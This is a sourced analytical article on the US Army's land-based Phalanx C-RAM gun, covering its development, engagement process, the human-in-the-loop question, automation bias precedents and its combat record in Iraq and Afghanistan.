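# C-RAM Centurion: The Land-Based Phalanx Gun as a Precedent for Autonomous Weapons

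## How a ship's gun was adapted to shoot down mortar rounds

The Land-based Phalanx Weapon System, or Centurion, is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun on a trailer, with its own radars, that the US Army uses to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds before they land on a base. It is adapted from Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. The Army deployed the land version in Iraq in 2005 as part of a larger network called Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM), which also includes radars, command software and alarms. The Army article *BOLC class gets glimpse of defense weapons* (Doddridge, 2017) notes that soldiers commonly call the gun itself "C-RAM". This is misleading because in the early years most bases with C-RAM had the alarms but no gun.

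The land-based Phalanx comes up often in debates about autonomous weapons. It can find, track and fire on an object in the air faster than an unaided person could, and it has done so in war.

### Mortars and rockets in Iraq

Indirect fire means rockets, shells or mortar rounds launched at a target the shooter doesn't need to see. US bases in Iraq came under heavy indirect fire in 2004. In January, mortars and rockets killed two soldiers at a base in the Sunni Triangle, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Troops and Iraqis Killed in Separate Attacks* (2004). In July, insurgents fired 38 mortar rounds at Samarra, north of Baghdad, and collapsed a building American and Iraqi troops were using. The attack killed five US soldiers and two Iraqi guards, and PBS NewsHour (2004) reported that rounds landing in civilian areas killed three more people. In September, *At Least 24 Dead as Mortar Attacks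 Intensify in Iraq* (Ludden and Kenyon, 2004) described one of the heaviest mortar and rocket barrages yet in Baghdad.

Most attacks did far less harm than the one at Samarra. According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2005), shells aimed at the Green Zone, the large fortified American area in Baghdad, usually hit nobody, but they tended to damage something, and the duds stayed dangerous until someone found them. The attacks were also easy to carry out. Jim Bloodsworth, who headed the test branch of the Army's C-RAM office, explained in a conference briefing, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (2009), that a mortar is quick to use, accurate enough and hard to locate. A rocket can be launched by remote control or on a delay, so its crew need not be nearby. Raytheon, which makes Phalanx, described the worst case in a 2006 data sheet as a crew that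 sets up a tube in a city, fires a handful of rounds and seems to vanish.

The Army already had radars that could trace a shell back to its launch point, and it could fire back, but doing so in a town put civilians at risk. On 3 November 2004, US troops near Balad fired 120 mm mortar rounds at the suspected origin of an earlier attack, hitting three houses and killing a man named Marwan Ibraheem. Iraq Body Count's *One by US mortar rounds in Balad* describes the incident, drawing on US military records released by WikiLeaks. Shooting down incoming rounds would protect a base without the Army having to shell a neighbourhood.

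### From request to first gun

In *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq*, Rider (2008) traced the programme to a request by the Army Chief of Staff in May 2004. In June, the US-led corps headquarters in Iraq formally submitted an urgent statement of need for a system to destroy mortar rounds. An Army planning board approved it on 10 September and ordered funding for a trial.

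The Navy's gun was an obvious candidate because it was already in production and had proved able to hit 155 mm artillery shells in flight. StrategyPage gave this ability as the origin of the idea. The trial took place in November 2004 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to the chronology in *C-RAM* (Bloodsworth, 2010), the programme's staff briefed the results to the Army's vice chief of staff, the Secretary of the Navy and the Deputy Secretary of Defense in January 2005.

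The detection and alarm network reached Iraq in February 2005, and the land-based Phalanx arrived at one forward operating base that May, according to the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*. The first gun therefore arrived eleven months after the June request, the same figure an Army general gave in Defense.info's *C-RAM* (2018).

StrategyPage described two guns in Iraq in June 2005, and an Army handbook entry, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011), says fielding of the intercept function began in the third quarter of fiscal 2005 (April to June). The first combat intercept came in March 2006. These dates rule out the claim on some trade sites that the first gun arrived in late 2006.

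In July 2005 the Army declared initial operational capability, the point at which a new system counts as usable in a basic form. Bloodsworth lists the July capability as "Sense, Warn, and Respond", which meant detecting attacks, sounding alarms and sending forces after the attackers. The list does not mention interception, although the gun was in Iraq by that summer. Bloodsworth places full operational capability in March 2006.

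In fiscal 2006 the test office counted seven bases with the alarm network but only one with a gun. By March 2009 Bloodsworth counted fifteen with the network and still only three with guns.

### One engagement, in order

An engagement starts with radars that are separate from the gun. U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)*, an entry in an Army handbook for 2012, lists the Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar and the Firefinder radars, a family that includes the AN/TPQ-36, under the network's "sense" function. Air-defence radars, microphones and infrared cameras provide more data. In Baghdad, according to Alperin (2009) in *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond*, the radars watched overlapping sectors, so more than one might detect the same launch.

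Their reports go to Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2), the Army software that joins C-RAM's sensors, alarms and guns. It matches up reports from different radars, evaluates the threat, gives the warning and directs the engagement, according to the U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The software can predict a mortar round's path because the round has no engine and cannot turn. Once radar has measured part of the arc, the software can extend it backwards to the launch point and forwards to the point of impact.

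Alarms then sound, but only where the round is likely to land. Victory Base Complex, the big American compound at Baghdad, had more than 200 alarm towers in 2010, according to *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010). This part of C-RAM works even on bases without a gun.

If there is a gun, FAAD C2 cues it, which means directing it where to search. Bloodsworth's diagram of the network shows that the link between the software and the gun carries, among other things, a track of the incoming round, a picture of the aircraft nearby and a message labelled "Fire Permit". The gun swings towards the threat and its own search radar looks for the object. When the system determines that the object threatens the defended area, the gun switches to tracking it.

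Raytheon lists two radars on the gun's mount, one for search and one for tracking, both in the Ku band (a range of short radio wavelengths). The AN/TPQ-36, which reference works sometimes wrongly give as the gun's radar, stands elsewhere on the base. Bloodsworth's diagram shows it and the gun as separate boxes, and the 2012 Army handbook puts the Firefinder radars under "sense" and the land-based Phalanx under "intercept". The gun's own search radar matters for arguments about autonomy because it means the gun does not depend on the network to find a target. In *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a Raytheon briefing, Martin (2007) said the gun could take an external cue or detect, acquire, track and engage on its own.

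Using the ship version as his example, Martin divided the gun's part of an engagement into six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment. A human can make a decision between "recommend fire" and "gun fire". In the Baghdad unit that Hiatt visited, an officer called the battle captain gave the command at this point, and the crew had three to 30 seconds from the alert to complete all their tasks.

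Phalanx corrects its aim continuously while it fires. An ordinary gunner does this by watching the tracers, but Phalanx uses radar, a method Raytheon calls closed-loop spotting. The radar tracks both the outgoing bullets and the incoming target, the computer measures the angle by which the bullets are missing, and the mount shifts to close the gap. This removes errors that no prior calculation could fully predict, such as errors from wind or a slightly misaligned barrel. Finally, the system assesses whether the target is destroyed, and the gun stops firing.

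### What the Army and Navy changed

According to Martin, the land gun's mount shared 99.9 per cent of its hardware with the Navy's current model. The changes were to the gun's surrounding equipment, the targets it searched for and its ammunition.

Programmers altered the software so that the radar would detect smaller objects, such as 82 mm mortar shells, where the ship version searches mainly for missiles and aircraft. Engineers also connected the gun to outside radars. A Phalanx at sea can carry out every step from search to cease-fire with the equipment on its own mounting, and early models had no link to the rest of the ship's defences. On land, the outside radars alert the gun earlier to a target that may be in the air for only a few seconds.

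In Iraq, the gun also had to work without a ship's power and cooling water. The naval mount draws up to 70 kilowatts of the ship's electricity while tracking and uses seawater to cool its electronics, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps. The land version has diesel generators and a water chiller on a trailer. Fibre-optic lines allow the crew to sit several kilometres away. With its trailer, the land version weighs about 53,000 pounds (24 tonnes), compared with 13,600 pounds for the later naval mounts.

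Martin accurately called the result "movable". A commander could relocate the gun, but it would not keep up with troops on the move. When soldiers installed one at Forward Operating Base Kalsu in February 2008, they first had to put up more than 50 concrete blast walls, build a guard shack and run power and fibre-optic lines to the site, according to Stabinsky, an Army public affairs sergeant.

The ammunition changed most. At sea, Phalanx fires solid tungsten darts that pierce a missile, and any that miss fall into the water. NavWeaps lists their range as about 5,500 m when the barrel points up at 45 degrees. Over Baghdad, darts that missed could have come down on people several kilometres away, and according to Martin's slides, the standard round "could be lethal". The land gun therefore fires explosive rounds, mainly the M940, that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing.

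The M940 round has no conventional fuze. Bulletpicker's *US Cartridge, 20mm MP-T SD, M940*, which reproduces an Army technical manual, describes a steel body with about four grams of high explosive, an incendiary charge in the nose and a tracer burning at the back. On impact, the incendiary sets off the explosive after a very short delay. If the round hits nothing, heat from the tracer eventually sets off the explosive instead. By this description the round has to hit its target, contrary to StrategyPage's early account, which said the shells burst nearby and sprayed the target with fragments. A mortar shell is hard to hit, which explains why the gun fires so many rounds.

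Raytheon, the manufacturer, claimed that debris from self-destructed rounds causes virtually no damage, which is plausible given how small the rounds are. But a round self-destructs only when its tracer burns out, and it can hit an aircraft or a rooftop before then. According to Martin, a system of this kind needs programmable "no-engage sectors", directions in which the gun will not fire.

### Rate of fire, range and the area one gun covers

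At its higher setting the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the magazine as 1,550 rounds, and

1,550 ÷ 75 ≈ 21 seconds

of continuous fire. (Raytheon's sheet has 1,500 rounds, which makes it 20.) The gun does not empty itself in one go. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, wrote of hundreds of rounds for each incoming munition. If a burst is 300 rounds, it lasts four seconds and uses about a fifth of the magazine, so the gun can deal with perhaps five targets before someone has to reload it. Reloading takes a little under five minutes on the later naval mounts. A large salvo could exhaust a gun well before that.

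The makers of the M940 round put its effective range at about 2,000 m; GD-OTS's *20mm C-RAM* (2017) gives it as "beyond 2000 meters". The technical manual gives the same 2,000 m for aircraft, which are much larger than mortar shells, so the figure is better read as an upper limit against mortars. The round leaves the barrel at 1,021 m a second, according to Northrop Grumman's *20mm x 102mm Suite of Ammunition* (2023), but air resistance slows it quickly. NavWeaps gives a flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 m, an average of about 540 m a second.

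The tracer's burning time determines how far the round travels before it self-destructs. Northrop Grumman specifies that the tracer burns for at least 3.8 seconds, just longer than the round takes to reach 2,000 m. The round therefore stays intact throughout its useful flight and explodes soon afterwards, at a distance usually given as about 2,300 m. The height of the explosion depends on how steeply the gun was pointing, although Kenney wrote that the rounds explode at a certain altitude.

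Those 3.69 seconds of flight also limit what the gun can do at long range. While the first bullet travels to a target 2,000 m away, the gun fires about 275 more. If the radar can't measure the miss until the first bullets arrive, nearly all of a 300-round burst has left the barrel before any correction takes effect. A mortar round approaching at 200 m a second also covers more than 700 m during the bullet's flight, so the gun must open fire when the round is still more than 2,700 m away to hit it at 2,000 m. At closer range, corrections take effect sooner, but there is less time left to use them.

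A gun with a reach of 2,000 m covers a circle of about 12.6 square kilometres, but it protects less ground than that. A shell falling on a building 1,500 m away may cross only the edge of the gun's reach, perhaps too briefly for the gun to stop it. The mount also turns only about 150 degrees to either side, according to NavWeaps, which leaves a blind arc of about 60 degrees behind it. Martin therefore recommended at least two guns for each site, placed so that both could engage. This fits the reports that two guns reached Iraq in May 2005 and the test office's count of a single base. When Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three guns for its airfields in 2020, Defense Industry Daily noted that the air force had wanted to defend an area, but the system could defend only a point.

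### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify systems by the human operator's role. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only after a person commands it to. A weapon with a human on the loop can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects targets and fires with no person able to intervene.

The land-based Phalanx's design allows it to operate in more than one of these categories. Martin's briefing advertised it for "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation", and Raytheon's data sheet describes automatic fire control with a manual override. The Army chose to run the gun with a human in the loop in Baghdad, where the crew's battle captain gave the order to fire.

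## What the human operator decides

Published accounts disagree about whether a human must act before the land-based Phalanx fires. Kenney, in the Army's 2012 article, described "a human operator certifying the target", which means the gun does not fire until someone acts. The defence analyst P. W. Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, wrote that C-RAM in Iraq and Afghanistan already shot down rockets and mortar rounds "without human command". Singer is also the source of the claim, which Human Rights Watch later repeated, that the operator can only veto the gun's decision to fire and has half a second to do so.

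An operator who hesitates too long lets the incoming round through if the gun needs them to certify the target, but lets the gun fire if they have only a veto.

### What the gun can do and what crews did

The naval Phalanx has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks the target, opens fire and assesses whether the target was destroyed, while a manual override lets the operator stop the engagement. In manual mode, the computer does everything up to recommending fire, but an operator must fire the gun.

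The land version kept both options, and a U.S. Army field manual, *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), still attributes "autonomous target detection and engagement" to the gun's radar. So Singer was right about what the gun can do. The best evidence of whether crews used it that way comes from the units that ran it.

The fullest description is in *First C-RAM Joint Intercept Battery Organizes for Combat*, by an air-defence major (Corbett, 2008). It opens with a rocket attack on a summer night in Baghdad. An Army operator receives the alert, checks that the airspace is clear using a Sentinel aircraft-tracking radar, and gives the order to fire. In a separate shelter, a Navy crew member releases a "hold-fire safety" and the gun fires at once. Two people from two services had to act before the gun could shoot. The scene introduces an article about how the units were organised, and it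 seems to describe a typical engagement rather than a particular one.

Other accounts from Iraq broadly fit this account. Alperin reported in 2009 that the gun would fire only after confirmation of the incoming round, but didn't specify who or what confirmed it. In 2010 Capt. Kristopher Perrin, who commanded the Baghdad unit, told Hiatt that the battle captain gave the command if the airspace was clear and the object "meets known criteria" for indirect fire. The battle captain Hiatt interviewed was a first lieutenant, whereas in Corbett's scene the operator at the console gave the order. The crew Hiatt described fired the guns remotely. An armed sailor stood at each gun around the clock to guard it and make the first repairs, and Hiatt doesn't mention anyone releasing a safety.

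According to the reference site NavWeaps, however, the C-RAM network itself "authorizes" the gun to open fire. This may be a loose description of the "Fire Permit" message in Bloodsworth's diagram, which could equally carry a person's decision or a computer's.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a human was in the loop in Iraq between 2008 and 2010. Corbett was writing for other artillery and air-defence officers, who would have noticed a mistake about who fires the gun, and Perrin was describing his own unit. The Army published all of these accounts and had reason to stress human control, but none of them was written to argue a position on autonomy. Singer's essay does argue one, but it has only one sentence on C-RAM and doesn't describe a C-RAM engagement. It mentions "veto power" when discussing two other weapons, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot.

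The hold-fire safety makes the two modes less distinct. With the safety on, a gun in automatic mode could do all the searching and tracking itself, and the crew would only have to release the safety for it to fire. The U.S. Army (2020) defines a similar control, an "engage hold", in its general air-defence manual as an order that prevents a system in automatic mode from engaging a specified target. A crew could therefore have run the gun in automatic mode and still have been in the loop. But if the crew released the safety for the first rocket of a salvo and left it off, the gun might have engaged the rest by itself while the crew only watched.

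Public sources don't establish whether that ever happened, which mode crews selected, whether one order covered one round or a whole salvo, or whether practice was the same in Afghanistan. They also don't show what happened in 2005, when, according to Corbett, the first battery had to work out its own tactics. The U.S. Army manual of 2022 mentions "engagement commands" going from the software to the gun, but its entry on the gun doesn't specify who authorises them.

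Under the 2020 manual, the legal authority to fire belongs to a joint force commander, who may delegate it to a subordinate commander. A mortar round's flight is too short to ask a headquarters for permission, so commanders must have delegated the decision to the engagement centre in advance.

### Decisions before an attack

Before an alarm sounds, people have made most of the choices that determine what the gun will shoot at. Commanders choose which bases get a gun. Michael Van Rassen, C-RAM's programme director, told Rider that these priorities changed constantly with the threat and that the programme concentrated on the largest and most important sites.

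On each base, someone has to place the gun and draw the boundary of the area it defends. In *C-RAM system protects deployed service members* (Klevemann, 2008), battery commander Capt. Mike Harrison said the intercept battery was responsible for rounds that would land in "that gun's defended area". The gun doesn't fire at a round heading just outside the boundary, and nobody has to decide that during the attack. Crews also need to set the no-engage sectors, which Martin described as "dynamic" as well as programmable, so they can presumably change with flight paths.

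Someone must also define the "known criteria" for a hostile track. The Army hasn't published them in these accounts, but Alperin described a sergeant in the engagement centre using radar data to work out the type, speed and trajectory of mortar rounds, so the criteria probably include similar measures. They could change. Harrison said that crews sent data back to the developers, who made corrections, and that the unit tried to keep up as attackers changed their methods. According to Rider, by May 2008 the programme had run six major demonstrations and ten smaller tests over three years, using data from the war zone.

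Commanders also decide when a weapon may fire. Army air-defence units work under a "weapons control status", which the area air defence commander or a delegate declares for a particular place and time. The most restrictive status, "weapons hold", generally applies when the threat is low or many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. "Weapons tight" and "weapons free" are more permissive. The 2020 manual covers these rules for air defence in general, but not how they applied to the land-based Phalanx. They would have mattered at Victory Base Complex because it surrounded Baghdad's airport.

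After all this, the operator has two things left to check: whether the airspace is clear and whether the track fits the criteria.

### Automatic aborts to protect aircraft

Software can also stop the gun from firing. Van Rassen told Rider in 2008 that some possible engagements "were automatically aborted" because the gun's bullets would have endangered friendly aircraft. He didn't say how many. The software can therefore block a shot that a person might have allowed, which is the reverse of the situation that most discussions of human control consider.

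FAAD C2 gets its data on nearby aircraft partly from Sentinel radars, which have equipment that helps identify friendly ones. The software presumably compares the aircraft's positions with the line of fire and cancels the engagement if they conflict.

An unnecessary abort loses one chance to intercept a round, on a base where alarms have already warned people to take cover. Failing to abort when necessary could bring down a helicopter with people on board. So even someone who would never let software start firing could reasonably let it cancel a shot without human approval. But if the radars miss an aircraft, the software can't protect it, and an operator looking at the same picture of the airspace may not know about it either.

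Automatic aborts could work with the gun in either mode, so they don't settle whether the operator certified targets or only had a veto.

### How much time the operator has

A rough calculation can test the half-second claim. Suppose the radar has a firm track on a round at distance D, and the gun must hit it at distance d. At speed v, the round covers the gap in (D − d)/v seconds. The system uses s seconds of this to process the track and point the gun, and the bullets, at speed u, need d/u seconds to arrive. The operator has whatever is left:

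decision time = (D − d)/v − s − d/u

The following inputs are assumptions, chosen for illustration: D = 4,000 m, d = 1,000 m, s = 2 seconds and u = 1,100 m a second. For a mortar round at 250 m a second, this gives

3,000/250 − 2 − 1,000/1,100 ≈ 9 seconds

and for a rocket at 600 m a second,

3,000/600 − 2 − 1,000/1,100 ≈ 2 seconds.

Real margins are shorter because the bullets leave the barrel a little slower than assumed and air resistance slows them further. Given the flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 m, a bullet probably takes about 1.3 seconds to reach 1,000 m, compared with 0.9 in the calculation above. The formula also assumes that the first bullet hits. If the gun needs another second of firing to correct its aim, the operator has one second less.

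| Assumptions | Mortar round, 250 m/s | Rocket, 600 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant bullet speed, first bullet hits | 9.1 s | 2.1 s |
| Bullet slowed by air resistance | 8.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Air resistance and one second of aim correction | 7.7 s | 0.7 s |

Half a second is therefore a believable figure for a fast rocket but much too low for a typical mortar round. The operator's time depends heavily on how far away the target is when the radar first has a firm track on it. With the original inputs, the operator would have half a second if that distance were about 3,050 m for the rocket or about 1,850 m for the mortar round.

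Crews' own figures also vary widely. Hiatt gave a range of three to 30 seconds for all the crew's tasks. Harrison spoke of giving people ten seconds to reach a bunker. Capt. Lloyd Sporluck, a battery commander in Basra, put the warning at three to five seconds (Harding 2010, *Base defense a joint effort*). Warning time runs until the round lands, but the gun has to hit the round before then. A mortar round at 250 m a second takes four seconds to cover its last 1,000 m, so a crew with three seconds of warning is too late to hit it at that distance. If the crew must certify every target, some rounds will get through because nobody had time to approve the shot.

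The calculation can't show whether the operator had to approve the shot or could only veto it, because a crew might have two seconds to do either.

### Whether so short a check is real supervision

In two seconds, an operator can see whether the display shows an aircraft in the way and whether the software has classified the track as indirect fire. Both pieces of information come from the network directing the engagement. *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations that let operators identify targets visually and an infrared sensor that helps to confirm threats on land. An operator probably could not use either to examine an 82 mm mortar shell in the time available. An operator who approves an engagement is therefore mostly accepting the software's classification of the object.

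The operator may still have information that the software lacks, such as that a helicopter is about to take off or that friendly mortars are about to fire. A well-briefed crew could act on this in two seconds because it has thought through such cases beforehand, but a crew that has stopped paying attention would add almost nothing.

People also tend to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Requiring human approval doesn't remove the problem. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Singer, the ship's Aegis system was in semi-automatic mode, its least autonomous setting, and the crew had to authorise the shot. They did so because they trusted the computer, which had labelled the plane a possible fighter, over data that pointed to a civilian aircraft.

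The closest evidence for the land-based Phalanx comes from Patriot, a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18.

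The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Afterwards, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that commanders could check the target before anything fired. Then interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F-18.

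This is a warning about any arrangement in which only a hold stops an automatic weapon from firing, as may have been the case with the hold-fire safety in Corbett's scene. The standby setting kept the system from firing until a person released the hold, but it failed because that person didn't realise that releasing it amounted to an order to fire.

Hawley blamed the Army more than the crews. It had encouraged them to trust the system without question, and after the 1991 Gulf War it had reduced their training and experience. Training relied on rote drills that didn't prepare crews for ambiguous cases. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated system. An Army general had described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley also doubted that people can stay alert through such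 long periods when nothing happens.

C-RAM crews faced some of the same conditions. Rider's figure of just over 1,500 local warnings between July 2005 and spring 2008 averages about one and a half a day across the network. Attacks must have come in clusters, but with between seven and fifteen bases, the average was roughly one warning per base every five to ten days, and most shifts would have passed without one.

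According to Corbett, soldiers and sailors each trained for about three months, with a six-week individual course, group training and a live-fire rehearsal. Many of the sailors had already worked with Phalanx for years at sea, but the soldiers judged the tracks. By Hawley's reasoning, how often they practised with false tracks or aircraft in the line of fire matters more than the length of the course, but Corbett doesn't describe this.

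Patriot has a harder identification task because it must tell missiles from aircraft at long range, in airspace that may contain both, and a mistake can kill a pilot. The land-based Phalanx looks for small objects on predictable arcs close to the base, and none of its intended targets has a person inside. If it fires at a false track, its bullets have no seekers that could lead them to a nearby aircraft. The automatic aborts address the main danger to aircraft, which is flying through the stream of bullets. The Patriot cases are therefore better evidence about how crews behave than about how often the gun would make a fatal mistake.

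Hawley accepts automatic fire in at least one case, a saturation attack, in which so many ballistic missiles arrive together that operators can't keep up if they approve each shot. A salvo of rockets at a base poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. If five rockets arrive within a few seconds and each leaves the operator two seconds or less to decide, approving shots one at a time would probably let some rockets through.

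## What the combat record shows

Public figures for the land-based Phalanx include the incoming rounds it shot down but not those it fired at and missed. The figures therefore show that the gun works in combat, but they cannot be used to determine how reliable it is.

### Iraq, 2006 to 2009

The first intercept came in March 2006, when the gun disabled a mortar round before it did any damage. Bloodsworth lists this as the first combat intercept by any Phalanx, on land or at sea. The 100th came in late March 2008, according to Rider, so intercepts averaged about one a week.

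The 1,500 or so local warnings up to spring 2008 outnumbered these 100 intercepts by about 15 to one. These figures don't give an intercept rate, because most bases with alarms had no gun and one attack could involve several rounds.

The Army doesn't appear to have published a total since 2008. The only later totals come from KBR, a contractor that helps run and maintain the network. It claims more than 6,600 warnings and more than 300 intercepts by the units it supported, or about 22 warnings for every intercept.

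Early results varied from base to base, according to retired Brig. Gen. Randall McIntire, who led a C-RAM task force in Iraq and spoke at an event transcribed in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021). At first the Army and Navy ran separate sites. Sailors kept the gun working but struggled with the Army's command network and supply system, while soldiers knew those systems but struggled to keep the gun working. McIntire said intercepts rose once the two services formed mixed batteries, but he gave no numbers.

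Britain deployed the gun to protect its forces in Iraq in 2007, and the Army handbook *Weapon Systems 2011* lists the United Kingdom and Australia as foreign customers. Rider's count of 100 intercepts covers attacks on the multinational corps, which included British troops, so British guns may have made some of the intercepts.

After the British left Basra, rockets killed American soldiers there. Retired Col. David Shank, McIntire's operations officer, told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance that attackers had fired 122 mm rockets every Thursday evening for five weeks, from at least 15 km away. The task force moved guns to Basra and had a successful engagement within 48 hours. This is the clearest case of commanders sending guns to counter a particular threat and soon getting a result, although Shank was recalling his own unit's success more than a decade later.

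### Afghanistan and the Kabul airport attack

The gun reached Afghanistan later. Retired Lt. Gen. Bob Lennox, who ran the Army's air-defence school from 2005, said at the same event that the delay had surprised him. By July 2013 a crew was test-firing one at Forward Operating Base Shank in eastern Afghanistan, according to the U.S. Army's *US soldiers increase base defense measures on FOB Shank*.

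The best-documented engagement took place on 30 August 2021, hours before the last American troops left Kabul airport. According to Defense Daily, attackers fired five rockets at the airfield. The land-based Phalanx destroyed one, three landed outside the airfield, and the fifth landed inside without affecting the evacuation. Shank understood that a Massachusetts National Guard unit had operated the guns and stayed at them until only five aircraft remained to leave.

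### Iraq since 2015 and the war with Iran

According to StrategyPage (2016), the Army sent a battery with the gun back to Iraq in late 2015 to protect a base from Islamic State rockets and mortars. A decade later, drones were among the main threats to American sites in Iraq.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian-backed militias began attacking American sites in Iraq. *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say* (Nazeh and Rasheed, 2026) describes an attack on 17 March with rockets and at least five drones. A Reuters witness saw three of the drones heading for the embassy. C-RAM shot down two, and the third hit the compound. Because the gun is the part of C-RAM that shoots, this is good evidence that the gun has destroyed drones in combat, although the evidence comes from one witness.

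A few days earlier, attackers had hit a gun at the embassy. The fact-checking site Misbar (2026) matched video of the strike to a spot where Associated Press footage from 12 March had shown C-RAM in action. The strike destroyed a radar dome and damaged other parts of the system. The embassy still had a working gun on 17 March, so it must have had more than one or repaired the damage quickly.

Two reports of later incidents do not name the weapon used. On 27 October 2026 the US embassy's "air defence systems" shot down two drones near the Green Zone, according to Iraqi security sources in Reuters' *Drone intercepted near Baghdad’s Green Zone, military statement says* (2026). Xinhua's *Explosive-laden drone shot down near U.S. consulate in Iraq's Erbil* (2026) describes a similar interception on 25 July. The land-based Phalanx is a plausible candidate in Baghdad because it was used there in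 March, but its part in either incident is unconfirmed.

There is no overall figure for the gun in this war either. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* reports an Army general's count of more than 1,200 missiles and drones, but that count covers all the Army's air defences in the region and isn't broken down by weapon.

### The 70 to 80 per cent intercept rate

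Many accounts credit the gun with stopping 70 to 80 per cent of incoming rounds. The earliest traceable version is from December 2010, when StrategyPage applied the figure to rockets and mortar shells "fired within range of its cannon". The site repeated it in 2016 and added that the rate had since gone up. It gave no source either time, and both articles date the first gun in Iraq to late 2006, more than a year after it arrived.

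Rider, the Army's article on the 100th intercept, uses the phrase "seventy to eighty percent" for the share of C-RAM's funding that the programme spent with other Pentagon offices. Someone may have misread it as an intercept rate, or the match may be a coincidence.

Even an accurate percentage would mean little without knowing which rounds it counts. Suppose attackers fire 100 rounds at a large base:

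- 30 never come within the gun's reach.
- 30 come within reach but are going to land outside the defended area, so the gun leaves them alone.
- 8 threaten the defended area, but the system aborts the engagement to protect aircraft.
- The gun fires at the other 32 and destroys 24.

These numbers are invented, but they show how far the rate can move while the gun's performance stays the same.

| Rounds counted | Total | Intercept rate |
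|---|---:|---:|
| Only those the gun fired at | 32 | 75% |
| Also aborted engagements | 40 | 60% |
| Also rounds left alone because they would miss | 70 | 34% |
| Also rounds out of reach | 100 | 24% |

StrategyPage's wording, taken literally, matches the 34 per cent row. In this example the gun fired at only 32 of the 70 rounds within range, so it couldn't have hit 70 per cent of them even if it never missed. If the published figure has a real basis, it more likely describes the rounds the gun fired at, or perhaps those that threatened the defended area.

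These percentages measure different things, so none is the single correct figure. The first measures how well the gun shoots. The last is closer to what an attacker experiences, but it counts an incoming round left to fall on empty ground as a failure.

The Kabul attack shows the same problem with real numbers. The gun stopped one of five rockets, or 20 per cent. Excluding the three that landed outside the airfield raises the rate to 50 per cent, assuming the destroyed rocket would have landed inside. If the other rocket was heading for a part of the airfield that no gun defended, excluding it too raises the rate to 100 per cent.

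### Lives saved by the gun and by the alarm

Claims about lives saved usually refer to C-RAM as a whole. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman receives C-RAM contract*, for example, repeats a claim of "hundreds of lives" and describes a system of sensors, alarms and guns. Riki Ellison, founder of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, said thousands of lives had been saved in Afghanistan, but he offered no calculation and his organisation promotes missile defence.

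When the Army was more specific, it tended to credit the warnings. Walker (2010), in *Army Awards PD C-RAM for Lifesaving Efforts in Iraq*, reported that the programme linked more than 40 sensors, with one recent effort covering six major bases and more than 90 square kilometres. Radars at the base under attack sometimes missed a launch that a radar elsewhere had picked up, but with the sensors linked, people still got a warning. Walker wrote that this had helped to save many lives, but did not credit the gun with saving any.

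An intercept also doesn't necessarily save a life, because most incoming rounds hit nobody and the alarm should already have sent people to cover by the time the gun fires. The gun adds protection for anyone who hasn't reached cover, and for aircraft, fuel and buildings. That could matter a great deal at a crowded airport, but the published claims aren't enough to measure it.

McIntire also described how the gun gave soldiers confidence. In a shop queue in Baghdad, he overheard a young soldier telling another that "Maximus", a gun on a nearby hill, kept her safe. He reflected that even if the gun had been out of order that day, she could still do her job with some confidence. This is an advantage for a commander, but it depends as much on people's belief in the gun as on its performance.

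### What the tests established

The Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2006, *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, is the closest thing to an independent public assessment. Its summary describes the sensing, warning and intercept functions as "very effective in reducing casualties", but its more detailed assessment attributes significantly better protection of bases only to sensing and warning. Only one of the seven bases had a gun at the time, and the report gives no hit rate or casualty figures.

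The test office praised the Army's rapid testing as a good model for urgent purchases. It also found that units were using ad hoc organisation and tactics they had worked out during demonstrations and in Iraq. C-RAM was not a "programme of record", meaning an established acquisition programme with long-term funding and support. The test office recommended that the programme keep testing improvements before fielding them.

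The U.S. Army's *Yuma Testing Systems for War on Terror* describes several years of testing, from the first concept to checks on equipment already in service. According to Bloodsworth, the Army's test command took part in every test from November 2004, and every modification received a safety confirmation and a report on its capabilities and limitations before it reached the field. A forensic team also studied data from attacks in the war zone.

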